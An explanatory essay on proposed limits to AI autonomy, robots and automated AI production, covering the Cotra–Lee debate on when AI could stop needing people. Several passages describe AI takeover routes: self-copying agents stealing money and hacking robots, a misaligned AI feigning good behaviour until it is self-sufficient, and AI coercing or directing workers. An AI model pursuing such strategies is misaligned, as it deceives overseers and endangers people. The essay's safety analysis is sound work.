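# Limiting AI Autonomy, Robots and Automated AI Production to Keep Humans in Control

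## What would be restricted, and why?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now writes much of the world's new software and speeds up scientific research, but it still depends on human work. People approve many of the actions that AI systems take, develop the next models, make the chips and keep the power plants running. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate all of this work. Some researchers and lawmakers want laws that preserve part of AI's dependence on people, so that humans are less likely to lose control of the world to machines. These laws would limit what AI does without human approval, general-purpose robots, and the automation of AI research and production. The idea has reached legislatures in the United States and the United Kingdom, where bills would ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing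 Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

### AI agents in late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, other agents or machines. A system that searches for flights, opens an account with the airline and pays for the ticket is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not. What an agent can do depends heavily on its surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, separates an agent's access, such as an internet connection or cloud computers, from its permissions, such as authority to run code, start payments or open accounts. Designers also choose how closely people watch an agent. One agent may wait for a person's approval before every purchase, while another works through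 the night unattended. Full autonomy is the far end of that range, where the system sets its own steps and carries them out with no human able or required to approve or stop them.

Agents have improved quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour; by the end of the year the best agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AI also speeds up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that models from Anthropic, another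 leading developer, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Robots are further behind. Robot arms can now use scissors and prepare loose-leaf tea, according to the forum post *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra says manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but grants that these are not yet very useful.

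### Human control and how people could lose it

Human control means that people can, in practice, decide what AI systems do, see what they are doing, and stop or reverse it. An operator who has a stop button but cannot tell when to press it lacks this control, as does a manager who approves hundreds of machine decisions an hour without reading them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar description from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose entry on loss of control refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording concerns a single model, but people could remain able to switch off any one model while losing the ability to manage without AI models altogether.

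Control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper stresses that one group may be in control of a situation while another is not, and that a group may lose control of details but keep it over the larger matter. For example, a firm whose AI agents choose its suppliers might lose track of individual contracts but still control the budget. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption to the things they rely on.

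People can hand work to a machine without losing control of it. They may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They speak of permanent disempowerment only where no realistic way back remains. Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but people might also keep control of a badly aligned one if the safety measures around it were strong enough, according to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Limits on autonomy, robots and production are such measures. They restrict what an AI system could do without changing its goals.

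In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes. This might take days or years, and it need not end in human extinction, though that is the outcome that worries people most. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step, without any seizure of power, because institutions come to need them less, as when firms need fewer workers and governments need fewer taxpayers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". That could happen in a growing economy, with most people materially comfortable for a long time. A closely related distinction, common in official documents, is between active loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine oversight, and passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily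 that their oversight is no longer very meaningful.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The experimental evidence does not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself to new computers. They rated loss of control to power-seeking AI "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability. The evidence was weak mostly because the test settings were artificial and may be a poor guide to behaviour in real use. The studies also covered only models available up to mid-2025, which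 today's best systems far surpass, and the review did not examine passive loss of control.

### The three restrictions

Human approval is the most familiar of the proposed limits. Engineers use the term "human in the loop" when a person reviews and approves an automated system's actions before they take effect. A law could require this for certain actions only. For example, it might bar an AI agent from starting a payment above a set sum, renting computing power or opening an account until a named person has approved that particular step. The agent could still read, calculate, draft and recommend freely. The choice of actions would matter a great deal, because an agent can do a good deal of harm through steps that look harmless individually.

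Limits on robots would apply to general-purpose robots, which are mobile machines with hands or similar tools that can do many different physical jobs. Humanoids are one kind. The definition excludes welding arms bolted to a factory floor and delivery robots that are only boxes on wheels. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, is most concerned about AGI in robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and powerful onboard computers. It recommends favouring specialised designs, requiring set levels of security and banning the riskiest combinations of capabilities. A rule based on these recommendations could require a licence for any civilian robot with all three features, without restricting the rest of the market. The RAND paper concedes that most, and perhaps all, such restrictions would risk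 harming economic competitiveness.

The remaining restriction would keep some steps of AI research and production in human hands. It applies to the AI supply chain, which is everything needed to make and run AI, including research, chip design, mines, chip factories and their equipment, power plants, and data centres and their upkeep. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would outlaw, among other things, any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as quoted by Reason. That clause is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones, with little or no human work. A comparable rule for production might require owners to keep human crews running and repairing certain machines in chip factories or power plants,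 rather than automate those jobs.

Approval rules limit what AI may decide, robot rules limit what it can physically do, and supply-chain rules limit its ability to exist and grow without people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario that helps show how these rules fit together. In the scenario, somebody releases a capable agent with no safeguards. The agent copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money to fund larger projects. It then hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its own control.

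An agent of that kind would ignore a law telling it to ask permission. An approval rule could still hinder it if banks and cloud companies also had to comply, so that no transfer or large order of computing power went through without a person's confirmation. Limits on robots would leave it fewer capable machines to take over. Supply-chain limits matter at the last step, because an AI system that killed the technicians would lose the chips and electricity it runs on, unless it were already self-sufficient. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, uses that term for an AI system that, together with its machines, could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Dependence on people would hold an AI system back only if it cared about its own continuation and understood what it depends on.

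The restrictions would act more slowly against gradual disempowerment, which has no attacker to obstruct. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people losing control through many small decisions that look sensible and save time or money, until switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods. An approval rule would keep a person involved in some of those decisions. Rules on robots and the supply chain would slow the replacement of workers, and so preserve whatever bargaining power workers have from being needed.

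Some gaps remain even if all three restrictions work as planned. Bengio and colleagues write that a severe loss of control requires AI systems to have the abilities to cause it, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Approval rules and robot rules reduce the opportunity. Limits on automated research might also delay the abilities. No restriction of this kind addresses the tendency, which remains a problem for alignment research.

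### Other reasons for the same rules

Governments have reasons besides human control to regulate AI agents, robots and automated factories, and a rule written for one of those reasons may do nothing to keep humans in control.

Protecting jobs would not necessarily keep humans in control. Bengio and colleagues treat labour-market effects as a separate risk and cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. A law that reserved supermarket tills for human cashiers would protect incomes, but an AI system trying to take power would not need cashiers. It could depend far more on a few thousand technicians who know how to keep chip-making machines running. Protecting jobs could still help prevent gradual disempowerment, because people who earn wages and can withhold their labour have influence that people living on a government allowance may lack.

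Product safety rules protect people from accidents. *The Rise of Generalist Robots*, a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization (an intergovernmental body), describes the European Union's Machinery Regulation as calling for clearer risk tests, emergency stops and safe spacing between humans and robots. An emergency stop helps a worker standing beside a faulty machine, but it would help much less against the danger Vermeer and colleagues describe, in which an attacker or a misaligned AI system exploits a flaw shared by many robots to turn them all against people at once. Most of those robots would be out of anyone's reach.

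Privacy rules could even make robots harder to control, and a privacy regulator would have no reason to notice. Because a household robot carries cameras into people's bedrooms, a natural rule would require it to process the images itself and send nothing to the manufacturer. That takes more onboard computing power, which is one of the things that make a mobile robot with good hands hard to control from outside.

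Trade rivalry is another motive for restricting robots. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the United States consider defending its robot industry against Chinese efforts to dominate the market, partly because robots from a rival state could be used for spying or sabotage. That security concern is serious, but a tariff that replaced a million Chinese humanoids with a million American ones would leave just as many for an AI system to take over, and subsidies for domestic producers might well increase the number.

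There is nothing wrong with supporting a restriction for mixed reasons. A staffing rule that a trade union wins for its members could keep people essential to a power plant just as well as one designed by safety researchers, and it would probably have more support from voters. But its effect on human control depends on what it changes in the plant.

### Three tests

The restrictions have to pass three tests. The first is whether obeying them would make a takeover or gradual disempowerment less likely, and by what route. The second is how much output would be lost, and which benefits of AI and robots people would have to wait for or give up. The third is whether companies that could profit from evading the restrictions, and states that suspect their rivals of doing so, would comply. A restriction can do well on one test and badly on another. A worldwide ban on general-purpose robots might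 do a great deal to keep physical power in human hands, but it would be expensive, and any government that doubted its neighbours' good faith would have a reason to build the robots in secret.

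## How many people does AI still need to keep running?

Rules that keep people in the AI supply chain can protect human control only while AI depends on those people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, but nobody appears to have published a detailed count. Any count also depends on what AI would have to manage alone. Keeping AI running for another month would take far fewer workers than replacing its worn-out hardware for decades, and expanding it would take even more.

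### Self-sufficient AI

The most demanding standard is self-sufficient AI, which could outlast humanity. Cotra proposed it in January 2026 as a more concrete milestone than AGI. To meet it, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely, using the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

AI systems would need constant repairs to power stations, buildings and computers just to stay powered. At first, they might fit more copies of themselves on the same hardware by compressing themselves into smaller models. Compression would eventually reach its limit, and further growth would require new mines, factories and power sources. Later, the systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic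 storms, which can damage power grids.

AI systems could have the abilities they need to be self-sufficient and still depend on people. Suppose they could operate robots well enough to maintain a power plant, but the plant's owners had left that work to human crews. If the crews died, the AI systems might have to build and deploy the robots while the grid was already failing. Cotra allows that they might find a creative solution, but her milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Owners choose whether to deploy robots, and governments can regulate deployment.

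Cotra doubts the gap between the two would last long. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as they could, because it would make production faster and cheaper. They are not in a heavily regulated consumer industry, and an AI company facing a slow supplier could try to take over that work itself. She guesses that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. A law to keep people in the chain would have to make that delay much longer.

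### From the quartz mine to the running model

AI hardware starts with miners, who dig high-purity quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon and slice it into thin discs called wafers. Chip factories, or fabs, use lithography machines to project patterns of light that lay out the circuits on the wafers. Other plants package the finished chips with memory, and assemblers build them into servers. Construction crews put up the data centres and the power supply. Once the software is in place, a model can run for as long as somebody keeps the equipment working.

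Machines do much of the heavy work in mining, but people still do what the machines cannot. In the debate with Cotra, Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that supplies some needed resource. Even if robots did 99% of the work there, someone would have to be at that mine to do the rest, and a worker at another mine or a technician in Taiwan could not help.

Only a few companies run the next stages. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea as the main chip manufacturers, with ASML and Applied Materials among their equipment suppliers. Lee suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks. He says people are still needed because machines break at all hours and because individual machines need settings that only their operators know. According to him, Taiwan has thousands of these specialists. Cotra suggests that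 a researcher could usefully find out how much of the physical work at TSMC is automated.

Anyone counting these workers would also have to decide how many to attribute to AI. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI video. Counting workers in proportion to AI's share of output would include nearly everyone in advanced packaging but only about one in eight of those who make advanced logic chips. That would understate AI's dependence on these workers, because a fab that cut its output to an eighth would still need people who understood every type of machine in it.

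Server assembly is harder to trace because servers have so many components, which come from plants in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

The best staffing figures are for construction. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, estimates that a megawatt of new data-centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled work. A megawatt of new generating capacity takes about 6 more, and transmission adds 0.05. On those figures, a one-gigawatt data centre with its own new power supply would take about 11,000 person-years, or 5,500 people working for two years. Electricians alone would work 1.8 million hours on the data centre. CSIS expects the American build-out to require between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030, depending on how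 widely businesses adopt AI.

But these are the people AI needs to grow. If they all stopped work tomorrow, existing data centres would stay on, because a different and less well-documented group keeps them running. Power plants have human operators, and the research group AI Impacts points out that countless parts of the system can break and somebody has to make the replacements. In an earlier article, quoted by a reader at Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines and underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failed servers. Robots have improved since, but most of today's humanoids still cannot do much useful work, according to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

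People also build and correct the software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. This includes those who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy the systems, but not those who only use AI at work. Many more people, often in poorer countries and without formal employment, prepare training data and check results. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how some also stand in for an AI system when it cannot handle a case, and cites a business estimate that the market for these services was worth $3.77 billion in 2024. A finished model would keep running without most of the developers and data workers, but it would stop improving unless AI systems could take over the research. Services that quietly rely on human stand-ins would get worse at once.

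### Where to stop counting

The people in this chain also depend on others. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked Cotra how anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, since someone also has to mine the ores and organise the transport. Globaia's interactive map of the chain traces sugar cane to its use in AI chips. Counting everyone who supplies a supplier would soon include a large part of the world's workforce.

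AI needs some of those people only because they support other workers it needs. Farmers feed the technicians at a chip factory, teachers train them and doctors treat them. If robots replaced the technicians, AI would no longer need that share of the farming, teaching and medicine either. The number of people AI depends on could therefore fall by much more than the number of jobs robots take over directly.

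Cotra avoids part of this difficulty by asking how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems. The answer depends on the smallest workforce that would suffice, which is surely smaller than the number now employed. Her answer for the present is tens of millions, which she openly calls a guess, and Lee did not dispute it. Research on the labour behind advanced AI models has only recently begun, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Modellers have little data. Korhonen, in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, simulates whether a hostile AI could build its own industry before the human one collapsed, and labels the model's values illustrative rather than empirical.

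### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI will probably not stop depending on people all at once. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines three thresholds by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left. The answer for every sector throughout history has been that output would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farms vastly more productive, but they would sit idle without people.

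A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy for anyone who wants to win the most games per dollar, because a human partner adds expense but no strength.

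Suppose people and AI together make 1,000 chips a day, and people without AI would make 400. If AI-run machines could make 50 a day alone, they would have reached adequacy. They would pass parity at 400 and supremacy at 1,000. The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Modern farms, for example, would lose well over 90% of their yield without machinery, by Cotra's estimate, and all of it without people.

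Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the rest of the supply chain. Adequacy in production falls just short of self-sufficiency. For example, if machines could make only 50 chips a day while 80 old ones failed, the AI population would shrink. Supremacy in production lies far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

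In April 2026 she thought AI research was very close to adequacy. Her best guess was that a research effort staffed only by AI agents would get stuck and halt within weeks, but she would not have been shocked to learn that the threshold had already been crossed. The crossing would be hard to notice, because nobody would hand research over to machines that could barely do it. It would be hard to notice in production too, because no company would remove all the people from a working fab to test whether it could run without them.

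*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. Redwood Research's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though its second milestone also requires AI to match people's contribution to winning wars. The wait between the two milestones could be shorter than these dates suggest, because each forecast allows some chance of a very long delay, and those chances add up and push the later median back. For another pair of milestones, Redwood Research expects a wait of about 1.75 years, although its medians are 3.5 years apart.

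Some people already think the research forecasts are too slow. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would pass a similar but somewhat stricter threshold during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

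The effect of faster research on production is less clear. Cotra expects the AI systems produced by automated research to learn new skills, including those of miners, electricians and chip engineers, from far less data. Reaching the production thresholds would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Her opponent in the June debate thinks this installation and building will take up most of the time.

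### The Cotra–Lee debate

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will probably happen within ten years and could happen much sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Other forecasters fall in between. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

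Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on machines that worked well years before they became common. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee knows of no technical breakthrough they needed. He blames some combination of reliability, maintenance and thin profits. He expects a robot that could stand in for a person to take ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines he thinks the job requires.

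Repair is central to Lee's case. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying, however good its software, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals after a cut. But Lee concedes that this objection depends on how many robots the AIs would need. If an AI population needed only a thousand robot bodies, it could keep replacing them even if they broke down every week. Cotra believes that today's humanoids are held back more by their software than by their bodies, and AI research improves the software.

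They also differ over tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on that know-how, because automating the work of Taiwanese specialists is profitable. Failing that, the systems might learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment shows how much fabs depend on specialists today, when nobody has recorded what they know. It is much weaker evidence about a fab where AI has worked beside them for years, and Lee accepts that some AI system might by then have that knowledge.

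Lee expects companies to keep using simple specialised machines, which are cheaper and sturdier than humanoids, and to hire people for the remaining work, such as carrying parts to a robot or unloading a self-driving truck. Once a machine does 95% or 99% of a job, it may be more profitable to build more of those machines than to automate the rest. The last part can also take a long time to automate. Lee says that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

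Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these remaining tasks, and compares them with language models. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, once companies trained them on a very broad range of text. Robots might likewise learn many physical tasks at once. The comparison is weaker for tasks that are rare, scattered and poorly recorded, because there would be less data to train on and less money in each one. Collier similarly said that suppliers far up the chain have less reason to automate than a leading fab.

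Lee asks why replacing workers would be so profitable even at the fab, if the machines would run no faster without them and the owner would save only some salaries. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained staff holds back new plants. Lee agrees that more fabs would be very profitable, but wonders whether the main obstacle is the specialists' unwritten expertise rather than the physical work.

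Evidence from data centres supports Cotra on this point. CSIS finds that labour is a small part of the cost of a data centre, while a delay caused by a shortage of electricians can leave hundreds of millions of dollars of investment idle. A company facing such a delay would pay a lot for robots, even if they cost more than the workers they replaced. Automation would not remove every delay, though. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the hardware maker geohot (2026) notes that a chip takes three months to make and cheap freight from China spends three weeks on a boat, whether people or machines are in charge. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, likewise argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. Both objections concern how fast a machine economy could grow, not whether it would need people.

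Cotra also thinks AI might skip this route. Very capable systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to make tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Counting miners and technicians would then be a poor way to measure how much AI depends on people. Lee does not rule out this possibility, but suspects it would take decades.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would change their minds. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots that companies make, their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If robotics advanced quickly but hardly anyone bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would put more weight on the share of the supply chain that machines of any kind had taken over.

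### Why the number matters more than the percentage

Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled people keeping an AI population running, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. Lee thought this kind of arrangement would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing to put up with it. He rejected the figure of a thousand and suggested tens of millions, but then said he didn't know.

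The workforce could become small long before it reached zero, and this is hard to see from percentages alone. Suppose ten million people sustain the chain today. If machines took over 99% of their work and the chain stayed the same size, 100,000 people would remain. At 99.9%, there would be 10,000. Moving from 99% to 99.9% would therefore remove nine-tenths of the people on whom AI still depended, even though the change would look trivial in a report on automation. If the chain takes fifty million people today, each of these headcounts would be five times as large.

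The chain is also growing. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. If the chain grew tenfold while machines took over 99% of the work, it would still employ a million people, and a government tracking jobs would see a healthy industry. Far fewer people might be enough to keep a smaller number of AIs running.

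Cotra says the danger of a takeover depends a lot on whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because an AI system might be able to coerce or recruit 1,000. Their skills matter too. Ten thousand people who carry boxes between machines would be easy to replace with other people, but electricians take four or five years to train, and if Lee is right about tacit knowledge, a lost generation of chip engineers could take decades to replace.

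## Does needing people keep AI under human control?

Even if AI goes on needing people, they will stay in control only if being needed gives them some power over what AI systems do. The argument that it would has four steps:

1. AI systems need human workers to power, repair and replace the machines they run on.
2. An AI system that killed those workers would therefore soon stop running.
3. An AI system with long-term plans would want to avoid this, so it would leave people alive.
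4. The workers could also refuse to work, so people could force AI systems and their owners to change course.

If AI systems depend on people, that is a fairly good reason to think they would not deliberately kill everyone while the dependence lasts, but a much weaker reason to think people would stay in charge. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved for nearly everything, yet the enslaved were not in control.

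### Why killing everyone might be suicide

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that humans could lose such a conflict without the AI winning it, because the power plants and chip factories it needs would stop without people to run them.

An AI system might plan to do all that work itself. But without practice, its future would depend on skills it had never tried, and AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. Cotra argues similarly in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that an AI system trying to take over the world soon would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. Its dependence on people would then provide some warning, even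 if it did not prevent the attempt. That warning would disappear once companies had AI systems running factories and power grids, because nobody would find it suspicious when the systems got better at it.

An AI system might not care about surviving, but AI Impacts replies that a system without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. That is probably true of most such systems, but there are dangerous exceptions. A system might want something it could finish within a week, or expect its developer to replace it next month and so have little to lose by making a risky attempt to seize power. It might also overestimate its abilities and start a conflict that neither side survived.

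One reader commented under the AI Impacts article that it overstates the obstacles because it includes no attempt to solve them from the AI's point of view. An AI trying to solve them might first estimate how long it could last on existing machines.

### Waiting on existing hardware

If people died, chips would fail gradually. If a share *r* of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, a share (1 − *r*)^*t* still works after *t* years, so the share left depends heavily on the failure rate.

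Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) ran 128 second-hand AI chips for a year. They recorded eight hardware failures, or 6.25 per 100 chips, and only one was in a chip itself. A restart fixed most other faults. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher failure rate from IBM, where 2–5% of the hardware in AI clusters failed each month and many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. The table below shows what would happen if the AI permanently lost one chip with every failure and the failure rate stayed constant.

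| Failure rate | Chips left after 5 years | Chips left after 10 years | Time until 1% are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% a year | 72% | 52% | 71 years |
| 2% a month | 30% | 9% | 19 years |
| 5% a month | 5% | 0.2% | 7.5 years |

The monthly rates probably exaggerate the losses, since an AI system with a few working robots could swap parts between broken machines. The yearly rate is too optimistic over long periods because chips wear out. Cao and colleagues had also discarded weak chips after stress tests. AI Impacts gives AI chips a lifetime of five to seven years, but recent experience suggests that they can last longer. Fortune (2025) reports that Google has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. According to the software engineer Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, which dates from 2020. An AI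 system that could manage with one chip in a hundred might therefore keep running for a decade or two.

Electricity would be a problem much sooner. With no crews and no fuel deliveries, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks. The AI system would need robots to connect its chips to solar panels and batteries, and then to make their own spare parts. Solar panels can work for decades, so a small population of AIs might survive. They would still have to restart chip production, without today's specialists, before their last chips failed. With no customers to serve, they could use slower and simpler ways of making chips, but the plan would still be extremely risky.

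It would be much safer for the AI to wait while people were still alive. If companies automate the supply chain as eagerly as Cotra expects, a patient AI system could behave well and do useful work until its owners had ended its dependence on people. Until then, nobody could tell it apart from a system that was actually safe. Staffing rules would make the wait longer, which would also be risky for the AI because its developers might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it.

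### Routes that need no robots

A much more capable AI system might need neither human workers nor robots. The tiny self-replicating machines that Cotra imagines might eventually run the AI programs and build copies of themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AI systems running on such machines would not need quartz mines, chip factories or electricians.

The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* says that AI cannot move its computation into living matter. If so, engineered organisms might do some of the physical work, but the AI would still need chips and electricity. The post gives no argument for the claim, and animal brains show that living tissue can do a great deal of computing. It is unclear whether today's AI models could ever run on anything similar.

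Staffing rules for chip factories and limits on robots would do nothing to block a biological route, which would probably begin in laboratories with human staff. An AI system would have to order materials and get people there to run experiments, so checks on those orders would be a more useful safeguard.

### Ruling people instead of killing them

An AI system could take over well before it is self-sufficient, because it may not need the consent of the workers it depends on. The same forum post points out that an AI could take control of the world without robots by enslaving people, and would need robots only to outlast them. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

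Many of the workers might not notice that an AI was in control. Most people in the AI supply chain already have no part in making their company's plans. A technician who replaces failed servers may receive each job from software, with no way to tell whether a manager or an AI system decided on it. An AI that controlled a company's accounts and messages could keep thousands of people working for ordinary wages, and would need to threaten only those who found out and objected.

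AI Impacts answers that the AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a small group that it chooses. The people with these skills live in many countries and hold very different beliefs. This is a good reply while the chain needs millions of people, but it gets weaker as that number falls.

dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, argues that force would not work on chip engineers in any case, because nobody can extract unwritten know-how from people who refuse to cooperate. Samsung and TSMC buy the same lithography machines and have comparable research budgets. Yet in 2025, according to dnhkng, more than 90% of the chips from TSMC's 3-nanometre process were usable, compared with about 50% at Samsung. TSMC also needed 12 to 18 months to train American engineers in Taiwan, although everyone involved wanted the training to succeed. dnhkng concludes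 that even a superintelligent AI would need human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years.

These figures show that expertise is hard to pass on, even between willing people, but not that experts would stop using it under threat. Imprisoned engineers in the Soviet Union designed good military aircraft for the state. Engineers who think their orders come from their usual boss have no reason to withhold their expertise.

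Earpieces would make workers easier to control. In the arrangement Cotra and Lee discussed, the AI supplies all the knowledge and people supply only manual labor, so any healthy adult could replace a worker who refused an order. Some people might accept this as a normal job if the pay was good. Companies could also use this arrangement to get around limits on robots. If the law banned humanoid robots from a factory, its owner could hire people and have an AI direct their every movement, which might also raise output. An inspector would find the factory fully staffed, but the workers would decide nothing and understand little of what they were doing.

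Anyone who rules by threat needs enforcers. Human dictators rely on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to shoot, and an AI without robots would have to rely on them too. A government or political faction might be willing to provide soldiers and police, perhaps because it believed it was using the AI for its own ends. Limits on robots would at least keep the AI dependent on such allies, who could change their minds.

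### Could workers stop the machines?

To use their leverage, workers would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do about it and stop work together. They would also have to hold out longer than the AI system or its owners could.

Samsung's chip workers came close to testing how much leverage they had in May 2026. Their union had announced a general strike from 21 May, but the day before, the company agreed to a new bonus for workers in its memory-chip business. The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, had earlier estimated that an 18-day strike would cost 18 trillion won in operating profit, as Kwon (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. Choi later told parliament that the union had not bargained on the assumption that it would strike. Few other groups of workers can threaten losses that large.

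The workers did not stay united for long. About 18,000 members left the union over the deal, which paid chip employees up to 100 times more than smartphone staff, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). The union lost its majority status, as Fan also reported in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (2026). By November employees were forming a sixth union, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). The government had meanwhile issued guidance that bonuses tied to a fixed share of profits could not be the subject of an industrial dispute.

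This dispute was about money, which made it easier to settle than a dispute over whether an AI system should keep running. But it suggests how an AI company might deal with workers who worried about its plans. The company could pay those who were hardest to replace so well that they would lose the most if they stopped the machines, and their colleagues might resent them for it.

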